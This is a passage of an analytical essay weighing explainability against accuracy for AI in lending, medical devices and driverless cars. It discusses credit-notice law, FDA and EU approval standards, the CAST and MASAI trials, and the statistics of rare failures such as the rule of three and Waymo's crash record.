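Long before the current AI boom, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, required American lenders to give their principal reasons for refusing credit. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just answer that the applicant's score was too low or that she failed to meet its internal standards. They must also describe factors the lender actually considered, but it can give a reason such as "length of employment" without explaining how or why that factor counted against her.

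In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular applying this duty to complex algorithms. In its view, lenders may not use such an algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. On this reading, lenders may use an opaque model only if they can get reliable reasons for its decisions.

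The Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons whatever the circular's present standing, because the circular only interprets the law. Its standing may affect how strictly regulators check those reasons.

Even accurate reasons can depend on how the lender calculates them. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. If an applicant has a modest income, one method might give her short time in her job as the main reason she was refused, while the other might give her income. This is the same difficulty as choosing the reference patient for SHAP, and it arises even with a simple points system.

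### One refusal under four rules

Suppose Anna applies for a loan of €20,000. She earns €30,000 a year, has been in her job for 14 months and has made two late payments. An opaque model estimates that she has a 12% chance of defaulting, and the bank refuses anyone above 8%. The bank's staff then change her details and run the model again.

| Change to Anna's details | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
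| None | 12% | Refused |
| Income of €36,000 | 9% | Refused |
| Income of €40,000 | 7% | Granted |
| Three years in her job | 10% | Refused |
| No late payments | 9% | Refused |
| Three years in her job and no late payments | 6% | Granted |

Under the GDPR, the bank could tell Anna that it used her income, time in her job and payment record, and that she would have got the loan with an income of €40,000. Ideally, it would add that three years in her job and no late payments would also have been enough. Anna can then check whether both late payments happened. If the model also used her postcode, the bank should tell her that too, even if a different postcode would not have changed the decision.

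To comply with Article 86, the bank would explain that its model estimated the risk at 12%, that a loan officer followed the model's recommendation, and that Anna's income, short employment and late payments were the main elements of the decision. If the officer had ignored the model and refused the loan because Anna's employer was about to close, the bank would have to give the closure as the main element.

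An American lender could send a much shorter notice, giving late payments, length of employment and insufficient income as the principal reasons. Anna would learn what counted against her but not what would have been enough to get the loan. The lender would also need evidence that these were the principal reasons. The table provides some, since it shows that correcting any one of the three lowers the estimated risk.

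The French rules wouldn't apply to a private bank, so suppose a public body runs the loan scheme and lets the model decide alone. The counterfactuals would probably not be enough, because Anna could ask how the model weighted her details. The weight of her late payments depends on how long she has been in her job, since removing them lowers her risk by three points if she has been there for 14 months but by four if she has been there for three years. An official could show her these calculations, but with dozens of interacting inputs, it would be hard to give an explanation that is both detailed and intelligible. The body could switch to a readable points system or have an official make the decision. Under the other three rules, it could probably keep the model.

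### What the price buys

These laws mainly protect people's power to contest decisions about themselves. Explanations can also reduce mistakes. If a credit agency has confused Anna with someone who pays late, the model may be working perfectly but using the wrong records. She is well placed to notice this, while testing the model on the same records would not reveal it.

A company that has to give up an opaque model to comply usually loses some predictive accuracy. In lending, this means that some people who would have repaid won't get loans, and some who do get loans will default. These mistakes can do harm, but a refused applicant can appeal, correct her records or try another bank. If the explanations help enough people correct their records, the less accurate model could still result in fewer mistakes.

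Even in this field, not everybody thought explanations should take priority over performance. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) quotes a 2020 study for the European Parliament, which recommended that companies make their best effort to explain individual decisions, but that this duty be balanced with "the need to use the most effective technologies".

The argument that a person needs an explanation to correct a decision in time gives no support to a rule that would put a more dangerous car on the road. A pedestrian can't contest a car's failure to brake in the half second before it hits her, and an explanation afterwards can't reverse the decision. She or her family may still be owed reasons, but that is a different kind of moral claim.

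Tumour detection is closer to the loan, because there is often time to question a result. A patient can ask for a second opinion, another scan or a biopsy. The explanation that the CJEU suggested would help her much less than it helps Anna, because "you would have been clear if these pixels had been darker" gives her nothing to check or correct. She can ask for a biopsy without knowing why the system flagged the scan, and the biopsy will usually be better evidence than the explanation. A scan that the system wrongly clears is a harder case, because the patient has no reason to contest good news. She is safer with a system that misses fewer tumours, even if nobody can explain how it finds them.

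## Why do medical regulators approve treatments and devices nobody can fully explain?

Medical regulators mainly want to know whether a treatment does more good than harm, and they don't insist on knowing how it works. They approved drugs on this basis long before neural networks could read scans. The same approach makes sense for an opaque AI device that researchers have tested as thoroughly as a drug, but few AI devices have been tested that thoroughly.

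### The legal tests

The U.S. Code (2020) lists seven grounds on which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new drug. Four concern safety and manufacturing, and two concern patent information and misleading labels. The last is a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug has its claimed effect. Substantial evidence means evidence from well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including clinical trials. If none of the seven grounds applies, the FDA must approve the drug, even if nobody knows how it works.

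A drug's label has a section on its mechanism of action. If the mechanism is unknown, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the manufacturer only to say so there.

EU law is similar. Authorities must refuse a medicine if its risks outweigh its benefits or if the applicant has not shown that it works. Applicants submit studies of how the medicine acts on the body, but an incomplete account of its mechanism is not in itself a ground for refusal.

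The rules for devices also focus on benefit and harm, though they often require less evidence. In the United States, makers of the riskiest devices must give reasonable assurance that the devices are safe and effective. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* compares the two main procedures for other devices. The De Novo procedure requires the maker of a new kind of device to demonstrate its safety and effectiveness independently. The far more common 510(k) procedure only requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device. The EU requires clinical evidence that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. It also requires the maker to describe how the device operates, but for an AI system, a general account of the network and its training would probably be enough.

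Knowing the mechanism can help when an ordinary trial is impossible. If researchers design a genetic therapy for a single patient, they can't randomly assign hundreds of people to receive it or a placebo. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft published in February, describes how makers of such therapies could generate evidence when the biological cause of the disease is known. The draft creates no new approval pathway and leaves the legal standards in place, according to a law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. Under this approach, understanding the mechanism makes up for scarce data, but a maker must still run a trial if one is feasible.

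### From aspirin to neural networks

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood and electroconvulsive therapy to treat severe depression for more than half a century, and they still aren't sure why either works.

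In 2019, Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used examples like aspirin and lithium to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He accepts that engineers should be able to explain a bridge's design, because they understand loads and materials well enough that a good explanation is strong evidence that the bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much less complete. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there, although most had a plausible theory behind them.

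Some theories have done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

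London also points out that doctors are often opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, the doctor has to adjust the treatment from experience, and she may not be able to explain her reasoning. An equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Researchers can at least run a program on thousands of cases and count its mistakes.

He also doesn't think doctors would necessarily learn much from a readable model. In one model for predicting hospital readmission, a negative cocaine test raises the predicted risk. A doctor who knows this still doesn't know what causes the readmissions or how to prevent them. She may even be worse off if she mistakes the association for a cause and acts on it.

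London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. He would restrict each AI system to specific tasks on which researchers have shown it is accurate. He would also have researchers compare it with normal care before doctors used it, in trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients.

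A well-known study of pneumonia is the hardest case for the view that a system can be approved without being explained. A neural network was the most accurate model for predicting which patients would die, but it rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

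Suppose 50 out of 1,000 asthmatic patients die with intensive care, but 150 would die on an ordinary ward. A model that learns from the hospital's records will put their risk at 5%. If the hospital uses the model to decide who needs intensive care, it may send these patients to the ordinary ward, where 100 more would die. Testing the model on past records would not reveal this problem, because 5% was the correct risk for patients who received intensive care.

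London replies that the model was accurate at predicting deaths under current care, and that the mistake would be to use it for allocating care without testing it for that purpose. He is right that these are different tasks, but someone has to notice the difference, and reading the model is an easy way to do so. A trial of the model for allocating beds would probably reveal the problem too, but perhaps only after some patients had died. Like Rudin's work on the electricity grid, this case supports building a readable model during development, but not forbidding an opaque one that does better in a proper trial.

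### A convincing theory that killed patients

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic warning against trusting a treatment because its mechanism makes sense. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. The beats can also turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would save lives.

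CAST tested this belief in patients with at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and randomly assigned patients to an active drug or a placebo only if one of the drugs had suppressed their extra beats. By March 1989, they had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). This design favored the theory, because it excluded anyone whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

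The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide early, when 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final analysis, in which 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs and 26 of 743 taking a placebo died over an average follow-up of 10 months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
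| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. An individual doctor would probably not have noticed. Among 20 patients on the drugs, she would expect 1.7 deaths instead of 0.7. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks would not have warned her either, because in the trial they were no more common with the drugs than with the placebo. The researchers stopped using the drugs without being able to explain why they killed people.

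Philosophers disagree about what went wrong, and Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, sets out two accounts. Jeremy Howick thinks the case shows that reasoning from mechanisms can be fatal when the body is complicated and poorly understood, and that randomised trials are often a better guide. Bennett Holman thinks this leaves out the role of the drug companies. They and the FDA organised a conference to settle whether trials for approval had to measure deaths or could measure extra beats instead. The chairman had industry support and prevented critical discussion of the theory. The FDA accepted extra beats, the cheaper measure, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee any benefit to patients.

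Holman's account is a problem for people who want to judge AI by its performance alone. The companies had performance data showing that the drugs suppressed the beats, but the trials measured a substitute for the outcome that mattered. A device's accuracy on old scans is also a substitute. CAST therefore supports testing outcomes rather than relying on theory or on measures that only seem likely to lead to good outcomes.

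CAST also illustrates why doctors still want to know mechanisms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's results to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. Because nobody knew why the drugs had killed people in the trial, doctors could not easily tell who else was in danger. A trial gives the best evidence about people like its participants, but a well-tested theory can help doctors decide how far to apply the results to others.

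### Advice that a doctor can check

American law does reward explainability in one area of medicine. In December 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The maker of excluded software can sell it without any FDA review. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency interprets the exclusion, the software must meet four criteria:

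1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

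The fourth criterion is a kind of explainability rule, but it doesn't clearly require an interpretable model. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the general method (which can be machine learning), the data behind it and the test results. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. The agency thinks it helps if a doctor can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a developer may use other approaches. A neural network that works on ordinary patient records might qualify if it were documented well enough, but its maker would have to convince the FDA that a doctor could check its advice.

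The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the advice. It also worries that people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions.

The FDA issued a more permissive version of its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another on 29 January. If only one option is clinically appropriate, software may now recommend that option alone. The FDA still considers such software a device, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program instead predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

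The FDA has removed most of the language that automatically disqualified software for urgent decisions under the third criterion, as the National Law Review notes, but urgency still counts against a product under the fourth. Overall, the changes let companies sell more products without FDA review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). The guidance is not binding, so the FDA could change its approach again without new legislation.

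The exclusion gives developers a strong reason to make software that doctors can check. An article in the National Law Review advises companies that want to avoid device regulation to invest above all in labelling and user interfaces that support independent clinical judgement. Some of this investment will produce useful information. But a company can choose a simpler product because it can sell it sooner, which may leave patients worse off.

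Suppose a company has two programs that recommend antibiotics. The readable program picks a suitable drug for 85% of patients, and the opaque one does so for 90%. The company can sell the readable program immediately, but it would have to take the opaque one through FDA review because it is harder to check. If the company decides the review isn't worth the cost and sells the readable program instead, five more patients in every hundred will get an unsuitable recommendation, even though no law bans the better program.

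The policy makes sense if doctors catch most of those extra mistakes. But the experiments in which clinicians received biased advice give little reason to expect this, even when the software comes with an explanation. There is also a risk that nobody will measure the mistakes, because the readable program is exempt from the review that might have revealed them. An exclusion is much easier to justify for a program that checks a patient's drugs against a published list of dangerous combinations, because a doctor can look up the same list and a full FDA review would add cost for little benefit.

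The first criterion limits the harm because software that analyses scans always counts as a device, however easy it is to understand, so its maker can't avoid review by making it simpler. The exclusion therefore gives developers no incentive to choose a less accurate design in imaging, where opaque systems are likely to have the largest advantage in accuracy.

### European transparency duties

EU device rules require instructions that state a device's purpose, its performance and any remaining risks. The AI Act's transparency requirement for high-risk systems also applies if the device needs certification by an outside body. The developer must also supply information about the AI's accuracy and foreseeable risks, and a person must be able to oversee and override the system.

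These duties probably leave room for an opaque device. A radiologist can interpret a cancer score from 1 to 10 if she knows how often women with each score turn out to have cancer, even if she can't follow how the network calculated the score. Few patients could use the right to an explanation in Article 86, because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

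Device makers don't have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems yet, and the omnibus of July 2026 gave them more time to prepare. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed treating medical devices much as the Act treats vehicles, so the high-risk requirements could apply to them only through future device rules. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it.

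### A large trial of an opaque device

The Swedish MASAI trial is a strong example of the sort of evidence London wants. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas, but it did not explain in words why they were suspicious.

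The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, and some are tumours the radiologists missed. The researchers wanted to show that using AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%.

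| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the ordinary rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its target because the top of that range was just below 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as a 12% reduction, from 93 interval cancers to 82, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that AI didn't raise the rate much, and much weaker evidence that AI lowered it.

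The increase in detected cancers is more convincing, but it is hard to know how much it helped patients. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might have grown too slowly ever to cause trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the optimistic reading because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. However, slow-growing cancers are often small too, and the published results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

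The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This matters for safety because breast radiologists are scarce, and they could spend the time saved on other patients. In MASAI, radiologists who worked with the program found 29% more cancers, so its opacity can't have been much of an obstacle to using it. This counts against the argument, made by some philosophers in defense of interpretable medical AI, that doctors might not use a black box and its greater accuracy would then save nobody.

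The trial didn't compare the program with an interpretable one, so we can't use it to estimate how many cancers an explainability mandate would cause radiologists to miss. But it shows that researchers can test an opaque device on a whole screening programme without first explaining how it works. A regulator that rejected the device because nobody could follow the network would give up a known improvement in detection for the sake of an explanation that these radiologists worked without.

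### Where AI devices differ from drugs

Aspirin is the same chemical that doctors prescribed a century ago, but a software company can replace its model every year. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, a mammography model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one, so more of these cancers would get a second reader in a system like MASAI's. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% and 45.0% of them.

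The update looks like an improvement, but nobody can be sure from old images that it would improve MASAI's results. A new trial for every version would be impractical, since MASAI took almost five years from enrolling its first woman to publishing its final results. Hospitals might have to keep using an inferior version while they waited for a new trial, but without one, the existing evidence gradually becomes evidence about a product that nobody uses any more. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, and regulators can monitor a device in use, but neither provides the same assurance as a randomised trial.

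New populations are a problem for drugs too, as the argument over flecainide shows, but software can also fail because a hospital changes its scanner. Even if the software works equally well everywhere, its benefits may depend on local practice. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so hospitals there could not save 44% of the work by dropping most second readings.

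The biggest difference is how much testing takes place before approval. As *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes, nearly all AI devices reach the US market through 510(k), which doesn't require makers to test them prospectively on people. Small losses can build up because each device is compared with an earlier one. If the tumour detection rate drops by one percentage point with each new product, a difference that a small test could easily miss, it will fall from 90% to 85% after five products.

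*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows how rarely anyone does what London recommends. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, or 78%. The three tested on patient outcomes make up about 0.2%. The rest aren't necessarily dangerous, and many have been tested for accuracy, but CAST showed that a good result on a substitute measure can coincide with more deaths.

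Recalls give some idea of what goes wrong after approval. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%), half of them within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported study of clinical performance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that missing information on such studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall, though few devices left the market altogether.

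These figures suggest that the FDA clears some devices before anyone knows enough about how they perform. But a recall can be for a software bug that has nothing to do with the AI, and a company that skips clinical studies may be careless in other ways too. The figures also don't show that opaque devices are recalled more often than interpretable ones.

London's argument therefore supports the maker of a typical AI device less than it might appear to. Doctors came to trust aspirin and lithium through long use, and regulators approve modern drugs on the basis of trials. A device with neither a trial nor a long record doesn't become credible because it is equally hard to explain. An interpretable model would at least let experts look for mistakes like the one about asthma, but the theory behind the heart drugs was also easy to understand, and many experts had examined it. If a regulator has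 doubts about an untested opaque device, a trial would do more to resolve them than replacing it with an equally untested interpretable one.

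## How does uncertainty about rare failures change the sum?

In the Swedish trial of 105,934 women, several in every thousand had breast cancer, which was enough to show that screening with AI finds more cancers. Fatal crashes are far rarer. The driving example assumes everyone knows that the opaque car kills 3.0 people per billion kilometres and the explainable one kills 3.6. A real regulator would have to estimate these rates from experience, which takes an enormous amount of driving. There may also be failures so rare that neither car has had one yet, and that possibility is the best safety argument for preferring a system that people can understand.

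### The rule of three

Suppose a car has driven n kilometres without killing anyone. If the chance of a death is p in each kilometre, and what happens in one kilometre doesn't affect the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest p they can't rule out is therefore the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

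Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n.

To show that a car kills fewer than 3 people per billion kilometres, its maker would need about a billion kilometres without a death. A car with a true rate of 3 would have a 5% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. Even a car ten times safer would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The 24 million kilometres that Teslas had driven with FSD in the Netherlands could only show a rate below 125 per billion, even if nobody died.

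In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this calculation for American roads in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes there killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or 6.8 per billion kilometres. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale.

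### Telling two good cars apart

Choosing between the two cars is much harder than checking each one against a limit. If each drives n billion kilometres, we expect 3.0n deaths with the opaque car and 3.6n with the explainable one, a difference of 0.6n. But both counts vary by chance, and for rare, independent events the variance of a count equals its average. The variance of the difference is therefore 3.0n + 3.6n = 6.6n, and its standard deviation is √(6.6n).

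For 95% confidence, the regulator has to ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 standard deviations, because two equally safe cars would differ by more than that only 5% of the time. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. So

0.6n = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(6.6n)

and n is about 144. Each car would have to drive 144 billion kilometres. At 10 billion kilometres a year, that would take more than 14 years, by which time the explainable cars would have killed about 86 more people than the opaque ones. After only one year, there would be roughly a one in five chance that the safer car had killed more people than the other.

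Kalra and Paddock found that a driverless car with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 11 billion miles (18 billion kilometres) to demonstrate the improvement with 95% confidence and 80% power. Their figure is lower than the example's partly because American roads are deadlier, and partly because they treated the human rate as known, so only one count was uncertain. They describe this as optimistic. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

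A regulator may never be sure about a small difference in safety, but a large one is much easier to detect. If the explainable car killed 6.0 people per billion kilometres, twice as many as the opaque one, each fleet would need to drive only about 8 billion kilometres to reveal the difference, which would take less than ten months.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

A regulator can save a lot of time by counting something more common than deaths. Suppose the two cars injure 300 and 360 people per billion kilometres, 100 times as many as they kill. The required distance is then 100 times shorter, about 1.4 billion kilometres per car, or less than two months of driving. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email to other safety engineers about the RAND study, suggested counting crashes. He pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags,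 which stop many crashes from being fatal.

This only works if an injury is about as likely to be fatal with one car as with the other. Suppose one in 100 of the explainable car's injuries is fatal, but one in 80 of the opaque car's. The opaque car would still cause fewer injuries per billion kilometres (300 against 360), but more deaths (3.75 against 3.6). This could happen if the network were very good at avoiding low-speed collisions in traffic but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian when driving fast.

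### What Waymo's record settles

The best real-world evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts in the first three rows of the table are based on its published results.

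| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Deaths alone | 3 or 4, at the US average rate | Not reported separately | Unknown |

The first three reductions are too large to be due to chance. This is true even of the third, because a fleet with only three such crashes is very unlikely to have a long-run average of more than nine over that distance. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The comparison divided crashes into 11 types, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

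Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It has a good reason to combine them, since a car that killed people instead of seriously injuring them would otherwise look safer. But the 95% reduction would be the same whether all three remaining crashes were fatal or none of them were. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a recent American rate of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have killed three or four people over this distance, though this estimate is rough because the roads in Waymo's cities aren't average American roads.

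By the table's figures, about 6% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers involve a serious injury or death, compared with less than 2% of Waymo's. Some of this gap may come from reporting, because Waymo has to report any injury that someone alleges. If the rest of the gap is real, Bishop's shortcut of counting injuries would have understated the benefit of Waymo's cars. Another system's crashes could just as well be more severe than average.

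Other evidence points the same way. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The institute considers the data promising but narrow, and a trade association of insurers still wants better data on the severity and causes of crashes (Washington, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, 2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for people driving the newest cars. Because the comparison was with the newest cars, better brakes and airbags can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

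All these studies compare Waymo with human drivers, not with a more explainable driverless car, so they can't settle what a mandate would cost.

### When crashes are not independent

All these calculations treat each kilometre as a separate trial, but cars with the same software can fail together. Two fleets could each kill an average of 30 people a year in different ways. The first has 30 deaths a year in unrelated crashes. The second has 27, plus a 1% chance each year of a software fault that kills 300 people in one day, which adds an average of three deaths a year. Yet there is a 90% chance that the second fleet will go ten years without the disaster, and during that time it will look safer than the first.

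An average can also hide a danger that depends on conditions. Suppose a car kills 2.5 people per billion kilometres in ordinary weather and 50 in heavy snow. If 1% of its driving is in heavy snow, its overall rate is about 3.0. In a region where 10% is, the same software would have a rate of 7.25. Waymo's cities get little snow, and it has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its figures are good evidence about the streets where it already operates, but weaker evidence about driving in a blizzard.

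Waymo's results also combine many versions of its software. Waymo argues, correctly, that splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for a useful comparison, but a new version could introduce a fault that none of the old ones had. The company tests each version before release and uses a safety case as well as the crash record to decide whether it is ready.

### The limits found in 1993

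Engineers met the same problem in aviation long before driverless cars. Critical aircraft systems are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so engineers running 10,000 copies continuously would expect to wait 114 years for a single failure.

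Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with probability theory. If all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another x hours is

t / (t + x)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, we would first need to observe a billion failure-free hours.

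Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this limit, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test team would almost certainly miss such a fault. But if 100,000 cars shared it and each drove for an hour a day, it would cause an error in one of them about every 14 months.

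Safety targets are easier to test for cars than for aircraft, because the EU's suggested target of one death in 10 million hours is 100 times less strict than the aviation target, and car fleets can be very large. By the rule of three, 10,000 cars driving eight hours a day could support the EU target with about a year of driving without a death. But a regulator has to decide whether to allow the cars before they have driven that year on public roads.

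Simulation can help. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but said the main doubt then becomes whether the test itself is trustworthy. Billions of simulated miles may not include a situation that the simulator's programmers didn't think of.

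Adding backup programs doesn't remove the uncertainty about rare failures. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't confirm that the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs vote on what to do, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Now suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, but two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years without seeing a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

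There is also experimental evidence against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than would be expected by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that suggests the input is difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. For example, two separately trained driving networks might both miss a pedestrian who is half hidden by glare.

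### The break-even point

An explainability mandate could save lives overall if it made a fleet-wide disaster less likely. Suppose a shared fault would kill 300 people. Each percentage point that explainability takes off its yearly probability saves an average of three lives a year. The mandate costs six lives a year, so explainability has to cut the probability by two percentage points, for example from 3% to 1%. In general,

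required reduction = extra deaths per year ÷ deaths in the disaster

| Deaths in the disaster | Required cut in its yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 30 | 20 percentage points |
| 300 | 2 percentage points |
| 3,000 | 0.2 percentage points |

The size of the disaster depends partly on how quickly somebody can stop the cars. If the operator could halt the whole fleet after the first few crashes and limit the deaths to 30, the mandate would almost certainly cause more deaths than it prevented.

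Even a reduction of two percentage points in the yearly chance of disaster is a lot. If the opaque fleet's chance is 1%, the explainable one can't break even, because removing the danger completely would save only three lives a year. We can't learn from experience whether the chance is that low. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to operate for 150 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability was below 2%. After ten years without one, the upper bound would still be 26%.

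The six extra deaths are uncertain too. If both fleets drove for ten years and had exactly the number of deaths we expect, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 1 to 11 deaths a year. The break-even reduction could then be between 0.3 and 3.7 percentage points.

### How knowledge of a design can count as evidence

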